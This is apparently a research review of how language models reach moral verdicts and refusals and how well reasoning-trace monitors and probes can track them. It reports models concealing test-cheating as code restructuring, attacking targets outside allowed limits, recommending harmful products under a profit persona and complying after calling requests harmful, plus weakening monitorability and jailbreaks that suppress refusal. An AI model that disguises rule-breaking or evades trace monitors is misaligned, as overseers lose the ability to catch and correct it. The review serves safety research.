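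The study used 227 pairs of short phrases, each with a better and a worse version that differ by one to three tokens. In 80 pairs the difference is moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In 107 it concerns another kind of norm, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip) or etiquette. The other 40 describe good or bad things without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators confirmed these categories without knowing which ones were intended.

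Each pair appeared once with the ending "is morally" and once with just "is". The researchers scored each phrase by adding the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The model's preference is the better phrase's score minus the worse phrase's.

They then looked for the attention heads behind this preference, which are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. To measure a head's effect, they used activation patching. They ran the model on the worse phrase but replaced that head's output with its output from the better phrase. If the score changes, the head contributes to the preference. They had already used a separate set of phrases to pick the ten heads in each model that looked most specific to moral judgment.

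On the new pairs, the models used those same heads to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut, so the heads are not specific to morality. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads carried the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90, and the heads were equally involved when something good or bad merely happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

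Liga and colleagues also removed the ten heads by replacing their output with its average. The table shows how much of the preference disappeared. The measure of preference differs slightly between rows.

| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| Ends in "is", after two example sentences | 18% | 21% |
| Ends in "is", with no examples | 24% | 22% |
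| Asks whether the phrase is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| Asks for a choice between options A and B | 24% | 21% |

The heads had a larger effect on 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, such as training a dog to shake hands or smothering a crying baby. Removing them reduced the score difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for removing ten random heads. Most of the difference remained, so these heads are only part of what produces the judgment.

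The last row of the table is the most relevant to refusals and actions because it tests the model on choosing an option instead of completing a sentence with an evaluative word. The average loss was similar, but the ten heads mattered more than every random set of heads in only six or seven of the 14 models. So in some models, the components that favor the word "wrong" may differ from those that determine which action the model chooses, which would make it easier for a model to call an action wrong and still take it.

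The models could still distinguish moral matters from practical ones. When asked what each phrase was "a matter of", they gave the annotators' standard the highest probability 81% to 92% of the time. But this information had little influence on the verdict. Removing the direction that carried it reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested, and reduced the other preferences less or not at all.

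### Features that respond to the word itself

Liga and colleagues also examined sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers often hope that each feature stands for a recognizable concept. With a feature for morality, a monitor could detect moral reasoning without relying on the model's wording.

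The features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones mostly detected the word "morally". They were nearly as active on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on a moral phrase. Across 14 sets of features, phrases that ended in "morally" but judged nobody's conduct produced 70% to 99% as much activation as moral phrases did. When the researchers left the word out, activation on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level.

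Ending the prompt in "ethically" produced about four fifths of the activation, "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. The word's position also mattered, since opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" hardly affected these features, even though the sentence was just as clearly about morality.

Monitoring such a feature would reveal little more than searching the trace for the word. Better features may exist, because these sets captured very little of the difference between the better and worse phrases. Some smaller groups of features did respond to moral content. Removing them lowered the preference on moral pairs by 5% to 10% in a few small models.

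Adding the word "morally" also changed the models' judgments. It raised the median preference on the moral pairs from 0.71 to 1.00, on a scale with a maximum of 2, and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.37 on pairs that didn't involve a judgment of anyone's conduct. This is partly because "is morally" makes a word like "right" or "wrong" more likely to come next. So an evaluative word can strengthen a verdict that immediately follows it, at least when the researchers supply the word. The study didn't test models that write the word themselves in a long trace. Even the models trained as assistants only completed sentences, without their usual chat format.

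### Intention, obligation and blame

A verdict about blame depends on facts about the person, such as what they knew and what their duties were. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) looked for these facts in the activations of models that reasoned step by step before judging. In one story, a general orders a strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader and a soldier both know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the platoon leader orders the strike on it anyway. The model rates each person's responsibility or blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high".

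The researchers labeled five factors in these stories: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, control over the outcome, and obligation to prevent it. They trained linear probes to read each factor from the activations of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Just before the verdict, intention and obligation were the easiest to read, with a balanced accuracy of nearly 90% in the three largest models.

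Probes could already decode the factors before the reasoning began. Their balanced accuracy, averaged over models, factors and layers, was 73.8% at the last token of the prompt and 71.1% just before the verdict. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%. In most layers of the three largest models, the probes also beat a classifier that used only the story's wording. This advantage was less consistent in the two smallest models, so the wording may explain more of the probes' success there.

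To test whether these factors affect the verdict, Yu and colleagues added or subtracted each probe's direction in the activations just before the verdict. They predicted that strengthening a factor would raise the judgment and that weakening the factor would lower it. To pass, an edit had to move the judgment in the predicted direction on significantly more than half the questions. Where both increases and decreases were possible, both had to work. The edit also had to beat three comparisons: no edit, a random edit of the same size, and an edit from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

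Intention and obligation passed for both responsibility and blame in all five models, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Across all five factors, 33 of 50 combinations of model, factor and task passed at 60% depth, compared with six at 20% depth and nine at the final layer. A pass implies a fairly large effect, because the smallest possible change is one level on a four-level scale.

These edits may have worked partly by changing the next word directly. People who had an obligation tend to deserve more blame, so a direction that separates "obliged" from "not obliged" could also separate "high" from "low" just before the model writes one of them. Han and colleagues found a similar problem with probes that detect the next word. Random and shuffled directions don't carry this information, so those controls can't rule out a direct effect on the next word.

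Edits at the end of the prompt avoid much of this problem because the model still has to write its reasoning before the verdict. These edits sometimes changed the verdict, especially in the Llama models, but the results varied a lot by factor and layer. Obligation and intention are therefore present in the activations before the reasoning starts and can influence the verdict, but the strongest causal evidence comes from edits made after the reasoning ends.

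Asking models to write about the factors helped only a little. Across 32 models, agreement with human judgments averaged 40.5% without reasoning, 41.9% with a prompt to analyze all five factors, and 43.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A trace that discusses intention and obligation in detail therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a more humanlike judgment than ordinary step-by-step reasoning does.

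### The refusal cliff

Research on blame distinguishes a verdict from the considerations behind it. For dangerous requests, the equivalent distinction is between recognizing that a request is harmful and intending to refuse it. Much of the best-known evidence on refusal in reasoning models depends on this distinction.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of reasoning traces about harmful requests. In models that often comply, such as the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's score rose during the trace and levelled off at a level similar to that in safer related models. The score then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are standard formatting that closes the trace. It fell little or not at all in safer models, including Qwen3-Thinking.

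Yin and colleagues call this drop the "refusal cliff". They think the model intends to refuse throughout its reasoning, and some of its attention heads suppress that intention at the end. If so, a model could write "I should refuse" as an honest statement of its intention and still comply, because of a change after the last word of its reasoning that no reader could predict from the trace.

But the probe may have learned only to recognize harmful topics. Its examples of refusal came from harmful requests that the model refused, and its examples of compliance came from ordinary, harmless chats. A probe that recognized only harmful topics would separate these two groups almost perfectly, so the validation accuracy of over 95% doesn't show that this one detects an intention to refuse. To learn the difference between harmful topics and refusal, it would also need examples of harmful requests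 that the model answered, and ideally of harmless ones that it refused.

The probe also learned only from the final token of each trace, while the high scores come from tokens in the middle, which include the model's own words about crime, danger and law. Activations can strongly reflect the word at the current position, as the features that detect "morally" show. The probe might score the middle of the trace highly because the text there is about harm, whatever the model goes on to do.

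The low score at the end of the trace is more informative. Harmfulness alone can't easily explain it, because the request is still harmful. Formatting alone can't explain it either, because the safer models also end their traces with formatting and their scores don't drop comparably. So the end of the trace probably contains information about whether the model will comply. There is weaker evidence that the model intended to refuse before that point.

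Yin and colleagues then identified heads that lowered the refusal score at the end of the trace. Removing 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers in poorly aligned models below 10%. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to compliance, although removing too many can make a model's output break down. The heads could be carrying forward a plan to help that the model formed during its reasoning, rather than suppressing an earlier intention. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop in the refusal score smaller and refusals more common, as one would expect if the reasoning itself leads the model toward compliance.

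The drop also has a practical use, however one interprets it. From about 40,000 training examples, the researchers used the 700 with the largest drops for safety training. In two distilled models, harmful answers on the JailbreakBench benchmark fell from 32.0% to 5.0% and from 31.2% to 3.0%. Training on the full set reduced them to 2.5% and 1.0%. Examples with a large drop may be useful simply because the model detects harm in them and complies anyway.

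### Recognizing harm and intending to refuse

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that removing one direction from a chat model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Many researchers then treated this direction as a measure of how harmful the model rates a request.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness along a different direction from refusal. They compared harmful and harmless requests that models had either refused or accepted, a comparison the refusal cliff study did not make. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few formatting tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model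 went on to refuse.

The researchers describe their main causal test in a forum post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No". Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not.

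The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence, because a general push toward refusing wouldn't make a model answer yes. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because the refusal direction promotes words associated with declining, including "No", so the model might give that answer regardless of any judgment about harm. When a reader of the post raised a similar concern, the researchers agreed that the direction may directly produce the words of a refusal rather than a deeper decision to decline.

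Other results suggest that one signal can change without the other. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the model's internal assessment of harm intact. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on that assessment. A detector built from Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

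Harm and refusal directions aren't always clearly separate. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they were closely aligned wherever both could be estimated, with a similarity of 76% to 97% of the highest value the measurements allowed. The two signals may share much of their representation, or the directions may look alike because the requests that models refuse are also the most obviously harmful ones. Refusal may also involve more than one signal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that mistaken refusals of harmless requests follow a different direction from refusals of harmful ones, and that this direction varies between layers.

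Moral judgment may also use more of the available information than refusal does. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested this in OLMo-3 by transferring increasing amounts of information between the activations for matched prompts. The effect on moral judgment grew to 0.66 on the paper's scale, while the effect on refusal leveled off at about 0.25. When the harm lay in the user's stated intent, the model refused even the most severe requests only about 17% of the time. The paper reports exceptions in other model families, so this may be specific to how OLMo-3 learned to refuse.

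*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), the study most relevant to the cliff, tracked signals of harmfulness and refusal in six Qwen models with reasoning turned on. Harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the strong refusal signal appeared only at the start of the answer, mainly from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. If other models work the same way, the high scores in the cliff study probably reflect recognition of harm. A poorly aligned model would then recognize the harm throughout its trace and fail to refuse when it answers, rather than abandon an intention to refuse at the end of the trace.

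Resampling shows that the first sentence of a trace can already make a refusal very likely, so the cliff doesn't mean that the verdict is open until the answer begins. A better test of the cliff would use harmful requests that the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, with a separate probe for each stage of the trace.

Given this distinction, "This is harmful" can be an accurate report in a trace even when "I should refuse" is not. A model could write the second sentence, which sounds like an intention, just because such sentences commonly follow a description of harm.

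### When the system prompt drives the answer

Evaluative words may also reflect a role the prompt gave the model. In *Faithful to the Persona, Unfaithful to the Decision*, Petrova and Burden studied models that recommended harmful products after a system prompt told them to maximize profit. The models discussed both safety and profit in their traces, so a reader might think they were deciding between the two.

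Petrova and Burden found that a "persona" direction, which represents the role set by the prompt, accounted for most of the answer. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, it appeared at layer 19 of 48, and they found the same direction with three methods. The pattern also held in four other models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, although the models' safety training affected whether the profit instruction was enough to change the answer. They think the model's discussion of safety expresses the values of its assigned role and is not deception.

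Replacing the content of the trace moved the outcome about two thirds as much as replacing the system prompt did. For example, if a new system prompt lowered the rate of harmful recommendations by 60 percentage points, a new trace would lower it by about 40.

That effect is far too large for a decorative trace, which could be replaced without changing the answer. But the trace doesn't fully determine the answer. If it did, the persona in the system prompt would affect the answer only through what the model wrote in its reasoning. Petrova and Burden found that the bias from the prompt roughly doubled again when the model gave its answer, after it had finished reasoning.

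The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with their claim that the trace expresses the prompt's values rather than redirecting the decision. Both could be true if a trace normally agrees with the prompt that produced it, and so reinforces the answer and seldom changes it. A trace with different content could still change the answer. Replacing the trace also changes everything in it, including any recommendation, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from evaluative words.

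These findings are provisional because Petrova and Burden have released only a summary and an abstract. Prolific's *Publications* page listed the work in May 2026 with the note "Preprint coming", but no preprint seems to have appeared as of December 2026. Without one, other researchers can't check how the replacement worked or how many cases it covered.

An experiment on refusal also suggests that both a model's activations and the text of its trace influence its final answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* pushed the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B toward compliance in cases where it had refused. This reversed 39% of the refusals when the original trace was kept and 70% when it was removed, so the text of the trace had been helping to maintain the refusals. The same push reversed 94% when the model wrote a new trace under it.

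The researchers then stopped changing the activations but kept the new trace, which preserved 48% of the effect on its own. The original trace also made refusals harder to reverse. These results show that the trace influences the verdict. It does not fully determine the verdict, however, because changing the activations reversed 39% of the refusals even when the reasoning text stayed the same.

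## What this means for monitoring moral reasoning

A monitor might use a reasoning trace to predict the verdict, catch a dangerous decision before it does damage, or judge how well the model reasoned. The same trace can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

Evaluative words in a trace can predict the verdict without affecting it, as long as the two are regularly linked. Catching dangerous decisions is harder because they are usually rare. If one run in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time but catches none of the dangerous runs. Detection requires nearly every dangerous decision to leave a visible sign in the trace, though it can tolerate some false alarms. In 100,000 runs, a monitor that catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others would raise 5,085 alarms, of which 90 would be genuine. That may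 be acceptable if a second check is quick, but not if each alarm takes a person an hour.

Grading a model's written moral reasoning is a way to evaluate its decision only if the verdict depends on that reasoning. Otherwise, the grade applies only to the text.

### The case for reading traces

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the best-known case for monitoring traces. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and UK AISI. They call traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety and give two reasons why a trace might reveal an intention to misbehave.

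The first reason is necessity. When a transformer processes a token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A late result can reach the early layers again only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which acts as working memory. People can usually understand that text because models learn to write from human language. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider propensity less dependable, but it has already exposed misbehavior, in traces with remarks such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

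Many moral verdicts don't meet the necessity condition. In Cox and colleagues' tests, removing the reasoning hardly ever changed a judgment about an everyday action. When a model can judge an action without writing anything, a monitor that looks for words like "this is wrong" depends on the model's propensity to write them. Carrying out a complicated harmful act is more likely to meet the condition, because it takes planning. This is a reason to search traces for plans before disapproval. It also fits the blackmail experiments, where plans influenced the outcome more than statements of motive did.

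Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that when a model doesn't have to write out its reasoning, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety. They also list ways traces could become less informative. Larger-scale reinforcement learning could make traces drift away from readable English, and new kinds of model might reason without words. Training that rewards final answers for looking good could also affect the trace, since the same weights produce both.

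Direct training on the trace, for example to keep offensive content out of it, is the most important risk for evaluative words. Rewarding a model for traces that sound conscientious could make the word "harmful" more common without changing what the model does. Similarly, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show traces to users, because users could report problems but developers might then feel pressure to make the traces look safe.

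### What developers reported in 2026

Korbak and colleagues urged developers to measure how well monitors can read their models and publish the results. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released many of OpenAI's tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They also committed the company to reporting results for its new reasoning models as long as trace monitoring remains important to its safety strategy.

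Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of interest about a model's behavior, in this case from its trace. The trace must contain the relevant information, and the monitor must be able to understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) draws a similar distinction between coverage and legibility. The trace doesn't have to be completely faithful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the trace. Likewise, a trace about a burglary doesn't need to explain that stealing is wrong.

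The tests take three forms. Intervention tests resemble hint tests, except that the monitor has to detect whether a change to the prompt affected the answer. Process tests ask which steps the model took, and outcome-property tests ask whether its output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², is in its basic form

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

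Unlike F1, this measure assigns 0 to any monitor that always gives the same answer, whether it flags everything or nothing. But the score doesn't depend on how rare the behavior is, so the monitor in the example of 100,000 runs would score well, at 0.855, even though fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that traces from GPT-6 Astra were less monitorable than those from GPT-5.6 Sol for most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, which left out or weakened the evidence. The gap mostly closed for long traces. Monitors that saw only the model's actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, but for both models they did substantially worse than monitors that could read the trace.

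On coding tasks that can only be "solved" by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the constraint. A search for words that admit wrongdoing would therefore find more of them in Sol's traces, even though both models broke the rule. OpenAI doesn't think Astra's wording was necessarily deliberate concealment.

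The other result comes from a test that added patients' opinions to health queries. The opinions shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of them, even when the traces were long. As with the cues in the moral choices in Blandfort and colleagues' study, some of those reasons may still have been genuine, but a monitor couldn't tell which.

The system card also reports UK AISI's tests of Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges. In a group of runs chosen because they were more likely to go out of bounds, every trace included reasoning about the task's limits. Astra still often attacked targets outside those limits, so discussion of a rule in these traces was no sign that the model would follow it.

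Other results weaken the necessity argument. UK AISI estimated how difficult a mathematics problem models can solve without a trace, with difficulty measured in minutes. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form and vocabulary of its trace more often than earlier models did, so the absence of a particular word is less informative. However, OpenAI found that monitors could still detect written reasoning when a task was hard enough to require it.

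This seems to be part of a trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how much models can do without a trace and how well they can control what they write in one. They consider both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties UK AISI tracks were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

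The decline isn't uniform, however. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found similar monitorability in DiffusionGemma and an ordinary Gemma model, even though DiffusionGemma's traces were shorter. Anwar and colleagues' training for informative traces also improved monitorability in all three models they applied it to after the models' traces had become less monitorable, for example through compression.

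Few of these tests involve moral verdicts. One that does is a sycophancy test that *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) builds from Scruples, a collection of real-life ethical disputes. Most of the others measure whether a monitor can detect a hint, a method or a broken rule, which are all easier to establish than whether a model took fairness seriously.

### What a probe adds

A probe can pick up information that never appears in the model's text. On dangerous requests, probes usually predicted the answer somewhat better than text monitors, though neither was reliable. The two also fail for different reasons, so disagreements between them are useful. If a trace contains words condemning a request but the probe predicts compliance, a person should probably review that run. OpenAI lists activation-based monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

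But a probe needs labeled examples, so someone must already know which runs were bad. It may also learn something that only correlates with the label, such as a harmful topic, and then be confidently wrong on a new kind of request. It outputs a number without reasons, so a reviewer has no reasoning to check.

Some experimental models feed their activations back in as the next input instead of converting them into words, so their reasoning is a series of vectors, with no text to read. To test whether probes could monitor such a model, Ramjee (2026, *Ulterior Motives*) built MoralChain, a dataset of 12,000 social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning written by GPT-4o. Ramjee trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on these written steps and gradually replaced them with vectors.

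The training also used two special markers in the prompt. One accompanied immoral reasoning, and the other let that reasoning affect the answer.

| Markers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral answers in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | 94.2% |
| Reasoning marker only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Answer marker only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

The second row is the difficult case for a monitor, because its answers look almost the same as the first row's and there is no text to examine. Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish the third and fourth rows, which have different answers, and then tested whether the probes could distinguish the first and second. At the first of six reasoning vectors, accuracy was 97.2% on the original comparison and 89.4% on the new one. At the sixth, it was 88.7% and 58.3%, and guessing would give 50%. A probe can therefore work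 well on the comparison it was trained on and nearly fail on a related one.

Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral early on and then suppresses it. A simpler possibility is that the probes detected lingering effects of the reasoning marker, which appears on only one side of each comparison. Ramjee argues that the design avoids this problem because both training conditions contain the answer marker, but that only prevents the probes from relying on the answer marker. The experiment does show that a model can carry a hidden state that makes immoral answers possible while its visible answers stay moral. It is weaker evidence that a probe can recognize immoral reasoning in a model that wasn't trained to produce it on cue.

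### Four monitors on one trace

An invented case shows how the main kinds of monitor differ. A user asks a model to write a reference letter in a former landlord's name and gives no further details. The model's trace reads: "A fake reference would be harmful to the new landlord. But refusing could be harmful too, if the user has nowhere to live. The old landlord has probably agreed to sign it, so writing it isn't harmful. I'll draft the letter." The model then writes the letter.

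The table follows the trace sentence by sentence, with 100 resampled continuations from each point.

| Trace so far | Uses of "harmful" | Compliance when resampled | Probe's estimate of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 60 of 100 | 62% |
| First sentence | 1 | 35 of 100 | 41% |
| Second sentence | 2 | 41 of 100 | 44% |
| Third sentence | 3 | 94 of 100 | 87% |
| Fourth sentence | 3 | 100 of 100 | 98% |

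A word counter finds "harmful" three times in four sentences and wrongly predicts refusal. Only the first use is a reason not to help. The second describes the effect of refusing, and the third is negated. The count could still serve as a rough alarm, since it shows that the trace discusses harm, but it would also flag traces in which the model refuses.

Someone who reads for the final stance correctly predicts compliance. This takes no skill by the fourth sentence, because the model has already stated its decision. After only the first sentence, the reader would probably expect a refusal, which the resampled runs show would have been a reasonable guess.

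Repeated sampling gives the most information about influence. The first sentence lowered compliance from 60 to 35, so the first "harmful" may well have mattered even though the model went on to comply. The rise from 35 to 41 could easily be chance. The large change came with the third sentence, in which the model assumed that the old landlord had agreed. These figures are for whole sentences, so they don't isolate the effect of the word "harmful". The sampling takes 500 runs, so it is better suited to investigating a case afterwards than to monitoring every conversation.

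The probe gives roughly the same results from a single run, and could trigger an alarm before the model writes the letter. It doesn't show why its estimate jumped. If it had been trained to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, it might have predicted refusal up to the third sentence simply because the trace was about harm. The table uses readings from the ends of sentences because a reading just before the word "harmful" might reflect only that word.

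None of these monitors flags the weakest part of the reasoning, a premise about the old landlord's consent, which the user never mentioned. To detect this, a monitor has to compare the trace with the request and check whether each premise has any support.

### How people read moral traces

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) report that people are not especially good at this kind of checking. They took 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, from a benchmark that labels actions acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step explanations. They left some intact and put one kind of error into each of the others. An omission removed an important premise or step, a contradiction made the explanation inconsistent, and a hallucination added an invented detail. Each scenario had one version with the benchmark's verdict and one with the opposite verdict.

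Each of 800 participants saw one explanation. They first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
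| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When there was no error, 15.5% of participants still reported one. An omission raised that rate by only about 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for a contradiction. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating.

Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who agreed more also tended to report fewer errors, but that correlation was weaker (−0.29). Agreement may have made them less careful, or finding an error may have made them agree less. Among participants who saw a flawed explanation, those who missed the flaw gave an average trust rating of 3.12, nearly the same as for a sound explanation, while those who noticed it gave 1.99.

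Confident wording made errors slightly harder to notice. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of explanations with phrases such as "it is evident that", compared with 50.4% of those with hedges such as "perhaps". The wording hardly changed participants' agreement or trust.

Models had the same weakness. Six models that read both text and images found 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In a separate comparison of prompts, the detection rate for omissions rose from 31% with a generic question to 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error, with no more false alarms. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised the rate to 90%, but it also caused half the sound explanations to be flagged.

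These explanations were written on request, and researchers had inserted the errors, so the rates may not apply to a reasoning model's own trace. Omissions could be harder to notice in a trace. Participants could compare the explanation with the picture and see that something was missing, but a reader may have nothing to compare a trace with when it omits a hint or a bias that swayed the model. Contradictions are easier to see, such as when a model calls a request harmful and then agrees to help in the same trace, because both statements are in the text.

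### Scoring the quality of moral reasoning

*MoReBench* uses a checklist in place of a reader's overall impression. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas in which either a person wants advice or an AI system must act. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal out of kindness, and the person asks whether to force it down. In another, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

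For these dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might require the reasoning to identify an affected person, explain a trade-off or avoid recommending something illegal. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model checks which criteria a trace meets, and each one met raises or lowers the score in proportion to its weight.

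The score is designed not to depend on which side the reasoning takes. To test this, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, and the two sets had almost identical average scores (0.53 and 0.55). This design makes the benchmark fairer on questions where reasonable people disagree. It also means a high score shouldn't help predict the verdict.

Across 14 models, traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful recommendations but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other logically. (The paper's text gives lower averages than its table, but with the same large gap.) The first figure may overstate the models' performance, because a trace can satisfy a criterion about bad advice by not mentioning it. In most model families, the largest model did not have the best score. The researchers suggest that larger models do more of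 their reasoning without writing it down. If so, a trace can score low because it is brief, even if the model did not overlook the missing considerations. Traces from closed models are usually summaries, so their scores also depend on what the summaries include.

Even if the trace doesn't determine the verdict, the score shows that the model can produce relevant considerations. This is somewhat useful to a person seeking advice, who can weigh those considerations independently if they appear in the final response. It is much less useful when the model acts alone. Mentioning every sick child affected by the reporting rules offers little protection if the agent would do the same thing without mentioning them. Replacing whole traces changed some moral choices on this benchmark, but that doesn't show whether the considerations that earn points caused those changes.
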